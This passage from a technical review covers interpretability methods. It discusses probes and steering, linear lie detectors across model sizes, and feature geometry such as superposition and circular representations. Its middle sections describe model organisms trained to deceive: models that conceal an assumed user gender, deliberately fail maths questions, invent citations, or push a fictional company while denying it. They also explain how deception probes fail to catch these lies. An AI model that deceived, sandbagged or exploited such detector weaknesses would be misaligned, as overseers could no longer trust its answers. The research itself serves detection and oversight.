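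A stricter test changes only the direct parent and then checks the higher levels. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, the model should also place it in Western Europe and Europe. For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, the country changed in 30% of such cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. The edits affect more than one level, but the continent changed more often than the country, so the change probably doesn't pass up the hierarchy one step at a time.

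Across the four models, good reading did not guarantee good steering. Each cell gives accuracy and then steering success:

| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
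| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

The gap is widest for organisms in Qwen3 14B, where the method identified the parent 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues take this to mean that the model encodes the information but barely uses it in this form. But Qwen3 14B may use the hierarchy through directions that their method didn't find.

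### Why a good reading direction may not steer

Even if a model uses a property, adding the direction that best reads that property to an activation can leave the output unchanged. Suppose an activation is h = (s + n, n), where s is the property and n is unrelated noise. A probe can read s perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Now suppose the output depends on the sum of the two numbers, s + 2n, and therefore on s. Adding the probe's direction raises one number and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum stays the same. Adding (1, 0), the direction in which s varies, does change the output.

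*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tests probes and steering at eight points in the training of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes read the target property almost perfectly at every size (AUROC of at least 0.99). But adding the probe's direction at one layer had no significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, and four of the other five effects had the wrong sign. Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal, and that the gap persists in larger models.

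The evidence for that order is limited. Readability was already near its maximum at the first step tested, so the study could not have shown steering working first. The property may also be easy to read from the prompt itself, which a probe on the untrained model could check. About two of the 48 steering effects would look significant by chance, and only one was significant in the intended direction. In the two largest models, the typical effect of a random edit was larger than the biggest steering effect in the study, so small effects would have been hard to detect. Xun found no effect at any edit strength tried, which makes it less likely that the edits were too weak, but the probe's direction may still have been the wrong one to push. A replication on two OLMo 2 models gave results in the same direction, but they were weak by Xun's own criteria.

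Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started from a probe direction that does affect behaviour and asked which parts of it matter. The probe predicts whether Gemma 2 9B will answer "True" or "False" to a factual statement when told to deceive. They used a sparse dictionary to split the activation into features with directions dᵢ and strengths fᵢ, so that the probe's output is approximately

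$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. Ablating 54 shared features changed 27%. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features.

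Some gap is unsurprising, because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False", so the ablation made the model say "False" more often without making it more truthful.

Part of the mismatch comes from ranking the probe's features by the size of w · dᵢ, which ignores how active each feature is. A rarely active feature contributes little to the probe's output, even if its weight is large. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity and ablated the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's output, 17.6% of the answers changed. This was more than when they ablated the 16 shared features, even though the new selection didn't use the model's sensitivity. For this probe, much of the apparent gap between what it reads and what the model uses came from ranking features by weight alone.

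## Linear probes on larger models

Most probe studies described so far used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Work on larger models has concentrated on lie detection, where a reliable probe could help people monitor AI systems. Detection scores tend to rise with model size, but the same probes can fail on a new kind of lie, and sometimes they score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

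These studies usually count a statement as a lie if the model makes it while believing it to be false. In practice, a model's "belief" is either the answer it gives when the prompt doesn't push it towards another, or a fact that its context or training has supplied.

### Better detection in larger and more capable models

*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) tested linear probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 13% over the whole range, with a correlation of 0.81. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* also reports that detectors are stronger in larger models, both for Llama 3 from 1B to 405B and for Qwen3 from 0.6B to 32B.

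The widest comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They chose trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question twice more, once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with one that encouraged lying through pressure, roleplay or a direct instruction. They compared four detectors:

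| Detector | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer |
| Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe | Activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when asked whether it lied |
| Unrelated questions | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions |
| Chain-of-thought judge | A second model's reading of the transcript, including the reasoning before the answer |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. For all four detectors, balanced accuracy rose with the models' capability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

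This trend doesn't necessarily mean that lies become easier to read from activations. The judge and the unrelated-questions method also improved, and neither uses activations. More capable models may more consistently follow an instruction to lie, which would make the labels more accurate for every detector.

Capability also differs from size. Cooney and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Llama 3.3 70B scores below a reasoning version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters. Within one generation, a larger model can be harder to probe. The DYL probe scored 0.80 on Qwen3 14B and 0.76 on Qwen3 32B. The correlations from Cooney and colleagues and the slope from Nordby and colleagues therefore describe different relationships.

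For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the number of parameters can mean either the total or the number active. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which models gave a wrong answer because the prompt hinted at it, although they had consistently given another answer without the hint. Detection was weakest in the two models with the fewest active parameters.

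The choice of layer can distort comparisons across model sizes. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used probes to study whether models internally distinguish tests from real use. They found that the signal followed a power law across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* later found no such regularity within model families. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer where the signal was easiest to read moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones. Probing every model at the same relative depth could make this shift look like a change in the strength of the signal.

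### A test with letters

The token a probe reads can also affect whether larger models appear to hold more information. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) show this for spelling, where the right answer is always clear, in *Character Information in Language Models*. They trained linear probes on 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to identify properties of a word, such as its last letter.

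They compared a neutral sentence, 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.', with the start of a question, 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. In the neutral sentence, they probed the tokens of "cat", which come before anything that could reveal a task. In the question, they probed the final token, where the model is about to answer. They held out whole words for testing and subtracted the accuracy of the best simple predictor, such as one based on the word's length or its set of letters, from the probe's accuracy.

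| Model | At the word, no question | At the final token, after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.307 | 0.257 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.344 | 0.434 |

The information stored at the word didn't grow reliably with model size, and about 70% of it was already in the token's initial embedding. The information at the final token grew with model size, gaining 0.091 relative to the word's own tokens for each tenfold increase in parameters. The effect of asking the question grew with size only in the later layers. In the first quarter of the network, the trend was indistinguishable from zero.

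The results suggest that larger models do more processing of the question rather than contain more information about spelling, which a researcher might conclude from probing only the final token. Acharya and colleagues can't identify what this extra processing is. The late layers may compute the letter, combine information from several tokens, or put existing information into a form that a linear probe reads more easily. The probe may also be detecting the answer that the model is about to give.

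Two of the study's controls matter for other scaling studies. The first was to remove shortcuts from the counting task. In the original task, words with three copies of a letter tended to be long, so length alone predicted the count with 44% accuracy, against 31% for always guessing the most common answer. Only two of the 16 models beat the simple predictors on the original task, while 14 did on the redesigned one.

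The second control concerns scores near the maximum. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own accuracy on last letters shrank from 0.424 in the smallest models to 0.013 in the largest, where the probe was already at 99% to 100% and had little room to improve. On a scale that doesn't compress differences near 100%, the trend was no longer significant. The same problem can affect lie detectors whose scores are close to 1.

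### Models trained to lie

The lies in the 31-model comparison came from prompts. To test lies that come from training, which may be closer to the case that worries safety researchers, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. All were versions of Qwen3.5 27B or Qwen3.6 27B. Some assumed that the user was a woman (or a man), tailored their answers to that assumption, and denied it when asked. Others deliberately gave wrong answers to maths questions in English, or invented citations.

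The table gives median scores for ordinary prompted lies and for the trained models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. Part of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary responses. To see how much, suppose that lies and honest answers have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. Then

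$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{best balanced accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.75 gives d = 0.95 and a best balanced accuracy of 0.68. On this rough estimate, about half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52 reflects a weaker signal, and the other half a threshold that no longer fits.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced this probe and reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest responses. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

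Cooney and colleagues also gave ordinary models a system prompt telling them to hide what they knew about the user's gender, to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the kind of lie. The Apollo probe stayed near chance, so it fails on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The DYL probe scored 0.85 with prompting, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. They ran this control only for the gender models.

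The chain-of-thought judge did much better than the probes on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the design favoured it. To make sure that the lies contradicted the models' hidden beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of those beliefs. The judge then read the same reasoning, so the test contained only lies that a careful reader had a good chance of catching. The selection didn't give the probes this advantage, because it didn't require the beliefs to be readable from activations.

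Cooney and colleagues used the filter because a model can learn to deny something by rote without believing the opposite. They also checked for beliefs with tasks unlike those in training. One asked the models to translate a sentence into a language whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen3.6 versions acted on the assumed gender in 78% of such tasks and the Qwen3.5 versions in 60%. This is decent evidence of a belief that goes beyond a memorised denial.

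These results leave three plausible explanations for a probe that fails on a new kind of lie. The training data may have been too narrow, so the probe learned features that accompany lies only in that data. The signal may be spread over several layers or directions, so a probe at one layer picks up too little of it. Or the model may not believe that its statement is false, in which case the statement was mislabeled as a lie. All 13 trained models have 27 billion parameters, so these results don't show whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect as models grow.

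### Narrow training data

A narrow training set can do more than weaken a probe. Suppose that a probe's score is f + 2c, where f is 1 if the answer is false and c is 1 if it sounds confident:

| Data | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training: confident lies, hesitant honest answers | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| New: hesitant lies, confident honest answers | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The probe separates the training data perfectly but ranks the new data exactly backwards, with an AUROC of 0, even though f alone is enough to identify every lie in both datasets.

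Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar result in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. In one of their test sets, the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous, although its other answers show that it does know. Six kinds of probe trained on other lies had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on this set, two-thirds of the way through the network. One of them, which read the activations after a follow-up question, scored 0.12. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on the same kind of activations from half of the test set, it scored 0.95 on the other half.

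Some signal must be present, because without one the old probe would have scored about 0.5 and the new probe could not have reached 0.95. The new probe may still rely on something peculiar to this dataset, such as the wording of the denials. Its score shows that a linear classifier can separate the two groups, but not that it has found a representation of lying.

A more flexible probe with quadratic terms did worse than logistic regression, averaging 0.42 compared with 0.47 over all four test sets and both layers. Neither layer was best for every kind of lie. Moving from one-fifth to two-thirds of the way through the network raised the logistic probe's score from 0.76 to 0.84 on one test set and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on another.

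The research group EleutherAI found similar reversals after entering a lie-detection contest in July 2026. It ran five linear probes on 28 datasets. Each probe worked very well on some datasets but significantly reversed the ranking on at least one. Probes also didn't always work better on larger models. On one of the contest's two validation sets, a baseline probe scored 0.950 for Qwen3.5 27B but 0.475 for Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters.

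Changes in writing style can be enough to break a probe. Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie, and probes separated the two conditions almost perfectly at every size. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a formal academic. A second set of probes had four of the styles in their training data and faced the other four in testing. These are the average AUROCs:

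| Model | Original style | Eight new styles | Unseen styles, after training on four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.983 |

The original probes perform much worse on the larger model than on the smaller one. Training the probes on varied styles removes the difference, so the apparent decline with size came from the training data. This is the clearest case in which a better training set made failing probes work without a change to the model or the type of probe. Kumar tested this change in training data only on these two model sizes.

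It is less clear that these probes detect lying. According to the same study, the model may have given the right answer in 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive, despite the instruction to lie. Probes that score close to 1 on such labels must be at least partly detecting the instruction. The augmented probes may therefore have learned to detect it across different styles.

More varied training data doesn't always help. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. Such a detector uses the whole network, so it can use nonlinear features that a linear probe would miss. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Training on more kinds of lie didn't close the gap. A detector trained on one false claim of inability worked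 on another, but not on unfaithful explanations. Poor transfer therefore can't be mainly due to the use of linear classifiers.

One response is to stop seeking a single probe for every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instructions used to create the training data account for 70% of a deception probe's performance. Matching the probe to a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved detection by an average of 20% in ten scenarios. This approach helps only when the researcher knows in advance which kind of deception to expect.

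Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained general probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. In most of them, the lie contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation. They tested the probes on Qwen3.6 27B versions of the seven behaviours from Cooney and colleagues, with the models' reasoning removed from the input. Averaging linear probes from several layers gave a median AUROC of 0.89, compared with the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported for the DYL probe.

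The improvement can't be credited to the training data alone, because the new probes also used more layers and the two studies selected their test responses differently. A much simpler method also did about as well as the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Across these seven models and an eighth that they trained themselves, this method had a median AUROC of 0.91, against 0.90 for the averaged linear probes. The models' output probabilities therefore helped identify untruthful responses, even though the models denied their hidden goals in words.

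### Signals spread over layers and directions

Nordby and colleagues report that the direction associated with deception rotates gradually across layers. They argue that this makes single-layer probes fragile and that combining layers fixes the problem. Combining layers improved AUROC by 29%, to 0.953, on a test where a model conceals insider trading. It improved AUROC by 78%, to 0.91, on denials of dangerous knowledge, the same kind of lie that produced the reversed rankings in Mistral.

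If the 78% is a relative gain, the single-layer probe scored about 0.51, or chance, so a single layer seems to carry no usable signal. If it means 78 points, the probe scored 0.13, so a single layer carries a strong signal with the wrong sign, which would match the reversal that Moustafa and colleagues found.

Rotation explains why a probe trained at one layer may not work at another. Rotation alone doesn't explain why a single-layer probe fails, because researchers normally train a new probe at each layer, and that probe can learn whatever direction the layer uses. Rotation may also make the errors at different layers less alike, so that averaging the probes' scores partly cancels them. In the normal model above, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 has d = 0.74. Averaging six such probes with independent errors multiplies d by √6 and raises the AUROC to 0.90. If all six make the same errors, the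 AUROC stays at 0.70. Real layers fall between these two cases because the residual stream carries much of the same information from one layer to the next.

More complex ways of combining layers and tokens have given mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once. On the eight models with hidden goals, its median AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.90 for averaging linear probes at one token. It did consistently better on answers changed by a hint. This suggests some signals are spread over tokens as well as layers, although the classifier's greater flexibility could also explain the gain.

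The signal could also be spread over several directions within one layer. To test this, Kumar used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and trained probes on only the first few:

| Components | Gemma 3 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

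Kumar concludes that no single direction encodes deception and that the signal needs five or more. The table doesn't establish this. A linear probe also classifies each activation by its position along a single direction, and probes on the full activations scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The first principal component is a poor choice of direction. For example, suppose one coordinate varies widely at random, while another is 1 for lies and −1 for honest answers. The first component follows the random coordinate and scores about 0.5, although the other coordinate separates the two groups perfectly.

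The results across different kinds of lie are better evidence for more than one direction. When Kumar applied probes to a kind of lie they had not been trained on, their scores dropped sharply. Retraining the probes on the old lies at the layer that worked best for the new ones lowered AUROC by 0.048 in the 12B model and 0.028 in the 27B model, so the choice of layer didn't cause the drop. Different kinds of lie may have different directions, but a probe would also fail this way if it had learned features peculiar to its training data and missed a direction that all lies share.

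*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* at least partly supports the second possibility. It used a language model to identify principal components that seemed to represent deception in general, and trained probes on those alone. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one that used the components known to transfer best on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. In the insider trading reports, then, much of the shared signal was present in the activations, but the ordinary probe had given too much weight to other features.

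### When the model may not hold the belief

Some failures may come from the labels. Hopkins and colleagues showed models several examples in which a star marked the right answer, then starred a wrong answer. The models often chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled this a lie about the model's reasoning. But the computation that produces the explanation may have no information about why the model chose that answer. In that case, no detector can find a belief that contradicts the explanation.

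Roleplay raises a similar difficulty, because a model playing a company's spokesperson may represent the company's version of events as true for the length of the conversation. Asking the same question in a neutral setting would reveal a different belief, but the model may not have held it during the roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues had another model recheck their labels with full information, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

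Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model in which the belief should depend on a single line of the prompt. If that line describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about GPUs towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies having this goal. For users on the free tier, it behaves normally, so the same denial is true. They measured how well their transformer probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from denials of goals that the model never had:

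| User | Is the Bird Labs denial a lie? | AUROC | Denials flagged, at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Yes | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free tier | No | 0.745 | 2% |

A detector that responded only to the words of the denial would score the same in both rows, so the probe must be using something about the model's internal state. The 0.745 in the second row suggests that the probe also responds somewhat to the topic of Bird Labs, even when the denial is honest. As with any probe, the result doesn't show that the model uses the same information to produce its denial.

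The hardest case is the model that deliberately fails maths questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried four kinds of probe on its denials of doing this, and all scored between 0.60 and 0.64. They argue that the model may not believe it has this habit when it is only answering questions about itself. The transformer probe's score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming, which supports this explanation.

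However, the same model seems to have had some relevant information that the probes missed. In its reasoning, which the probes didn't see, it sometimes stated that it was trained to underperform on English maths. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, scored 0.80 on the same denials, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" scored 0.72. Both scores are low for those methods but higher than any of the probes' scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the wording may matter, since this model's reasoning describes what it "was trained to do", while the others describe what they do or know. If so, the failure is at least partly due to training data rather than a missing belief.

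## Features stored across many directions

Better training data fixed some of the failing lie detectors, but it can't help when a model stores information in a form the probe can't read. Single-neuron patching misses a feature spread over many neurons, though a linear probe can find it easily. Both methods fail when the model stores features in certain other ways.

### One direction, many neurons

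Suppose a feature adds 0.1 to each of 100 neurons, and each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Reading one neuron gives an AUROC of 0.56. A linear probe with a weight of 0.1 on every neuron gives an AUROC of 0.92, because the feature raises its output by 1 while the noise in that output still has a standard deviation of 0.5.

Now ignore the noise and suppose that the next layer responds only if this weighted sum exceeds 0.5. Restoring one neuron in a corrupted run raises the sum from 0 to 0.01, and corrupting one in a clean run lowers it from 1 to 0.99. Neither changes the response, so patching gives all 100 neurons a score of zero in both directions. Patching along the probe's direction w (here a unit vector) would work:

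$$h' = h_{\text{corrupted}} + w\,\big(w \cdot (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})\big)$$

This moves every neuron at once, but the researcher has to know the direction first.

### The exclusive-or

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. If a model stores features a and b as two coordinates, each 0 or 1, a linear probe w₁a + w₂b + c for their XOR must be positive at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. No linear probe can satisfy both, so the best one classifies three of the four points correctly (75%), for example by detecting "a or b".

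A third coordinate that stores "a and b" solves the problem:

| a | b | a and b | a + b − 2 × (a and b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column, the XOR, is a linear function of the first three. A single MLP neuron computes the extra coordinate as max(0, a + b − 1).

Patching can also give misleading results when the output is the XOR of two features, a and b. Changing a from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when b is 0 and lowers it by 1 when b is 1. The average effect of a over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt is therefore zero, even though a affects the output on every prompt.

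Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found that linear probes on Llama 2 13B could recover XORs that the model had no obvious reason to compute. The inputs were 1,500 statements about cities and their negations, half prefixed with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Probes identified the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'" almost perfectly. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the two separate features, but accuracy on the XOR no longer exceeded 75%, so the probe's near-perfect accuracy on the original model depends on something the model learned.

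A probe's ability to read the XOR of two features, a and b, may be a side effect of other computations. One reply to Marks suggests that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, perhaps because the two share some attention heads. If a third coordinate rises by just 0.05 when a and b are both present, a probe can recover the XOR by multiplying that coordinate by −40 and adding the coordinates for a and b, as long as the noise is small enough. In that case, a successful probe would not show whether the model uses the XOR.

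It is also unclear how common this is. Another reply describes an attempt on a different model, using the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of a product review. Probes scored above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR. In a third experiment, on Pythia-70M, XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

Stored XORs could make probes fail on new data. Write a and b as 1 or −1, so that their product ab is −1 exactly when the XOR is true. Suppose the model stores a with strength 1 and ab with strength s. If b is always 1 in the training data, both coordinates predict a, and the probe learns weights proportional to (1, s). When b becomes −1, the probe's score is (1 − s²)a:

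| Strength of the XOR | Score on new data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91a | Still correct |
| 1 | 0 | Chance |
| 2 | −3a | Reversed |

This is one possible cause of the reversed rankings in lie detection. In Marks's data, the XOR was much weaker than the two separate features. It appeared only from about the sixth principal component, while the features appeared in the first three. A truth probe trained on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements, as expected when s is small, but probes transferred less well from plain to negated statements.

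### How superposition interferes with reading

In the pentagon of overlapping directions that Elhage and colleagues found, the directions of neighbouring features have a dot product of 0.31, and those of the other pairs have a dot product of −0.81. Reading feature 1 by projecting onto its direction gives:

| Active features | Reading for feature 1 |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 |
| One neighbour | 0.31 |
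| Both neighbours | 0.62 |
| Feature 1 and one non-neighbour | 0.19 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the third row is a false alarm and the fourth is a miss. Interventions have the same problem, since adding feature 1's direction also changes the readings of the other four. Unlike a linear probe, the toy networks filter their outputs to reduce the interference. A nonlinear output sets negative values to zero, and a small negative bias removes weak positive ones.

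Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|v_i\|^4}{\sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)^2}$$

Here vᵢ is the vector that represents feature i, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. In the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²), or 2.5, so each feature gets two-fifths of a dimension, and the five share two dimensions. When the researchers trained networks with 30 dimensions to represent 400 equally important features, the scores clustered at fractions that match simple shapes, such as 1/2 for pairs of opposite directions and 2/3 for triangles. They suspect that some of this neatness is peculiar to the toy model.

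Large models have more dimensions, so their feature directions can overlap less. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other features are active with strength 1, their combined interference has a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is low enough for a probe to work. With 1,000 active, the standard deviation is about 0.49.

Interference also depends on the data. In the toy networks, features that often occur together tend to get perpendicular directions. One network stored two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, with almost no overlap within a group. A probe trained on inputs that activate only one group would encounter little interference, but much more on inputs that activate both. If real models do the same, testing on a narrow dataset can lead researchers to underestimate how much other features interfere with the one they are probing.

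### Circles and spokes

Some features need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds of the second. A feature whose values form a circle meets neither condition, so it is irreducible.

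"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. If Monday is day 0, the position of day k is (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). Removing the second coordinate leaves Monday distinct but merges Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Ablating one direction would therefore leave much of the information behind. A linear probe that predicts the day's number from 0 to 6 explains only about two-thirds of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but have the most distant numbers. A probe with a separate output for each day would classify all seven correctly.

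To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 prompts correctly, so the shape alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

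They also found that "very early on Monday" shifted the representation in Mistral towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. In Llama, clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the activation around the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

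Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2, and the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Superposition might produce much the same pattern by packing seven mutually exclusive features into two dimensions, but that wouldn't explain why the days are in calendar order.

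It is uncertain how common multi-dimensional features are. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 clusters of features in GPT-2 and found few that they could interpret.

### Codes that use magnitude

A network can also store several items along the same direction at different scales. Suppose two items, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 or −1, and the network stores h = x₁ + 0.1x₂:

| h | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
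| 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.9 | −1 | 1 |
| −1.1 | −1 | −1 |

A threshold at zero recovers x₁, but no single threshold recovers x₂, because the values of x₂ alternate down the table. A decoder has to recover x₁ first, subtract its contribution, and then decode x₂ from the remainder.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code like this in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. They call it an onion representation, because the network outputs the largest item first and then removes it to reach the next. They tried to replace chosen tokens in the network's memory in three ways. The table shows how often the network then repeated the intended sequence:

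| Size of the network's memory | One linear subspace per token | One linear subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At size 64, linear probes and small neural networks both failed to read the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed one token at a time succeeded. A more flexible probe can therefore still fail if it has the wrong form.

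The linear methods work better in larger networks, which suggests that networks use separate subspaces when they have room. Csordás and colleagues, who didn't test transformers, warn against assuming that large language models avoid the problem, because these models have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream. In the last row, two quite different descriptions of the same memory both pass the intervention test, so passing it doesn't show that a description is the only correct one.

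### Recovering features with sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary tries to find a model's features without being told what to look for. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder, approximates an activation x as a sum of learned directions dᵢ:

$$x \approx \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The dictionary has many more directions than x has dimensions, but only a few of the strengths fᵢ are nonzero on any one input, because training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while penalizing or limiting the number of active features. In the pentagon, for example, a dictionary with five directions could describe an activation by the one feature that produced it, but a method limited to two perpendicular directions couldn't.

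Each form of storage should therefore look different to each tool:

| Form of storage | Patching one neuron | Linear probe | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction over many neurons | Little or no effect | Reads it | One feature |
| Superposition | Affects several features | Reads it with interference | One feature, if few are active at once |
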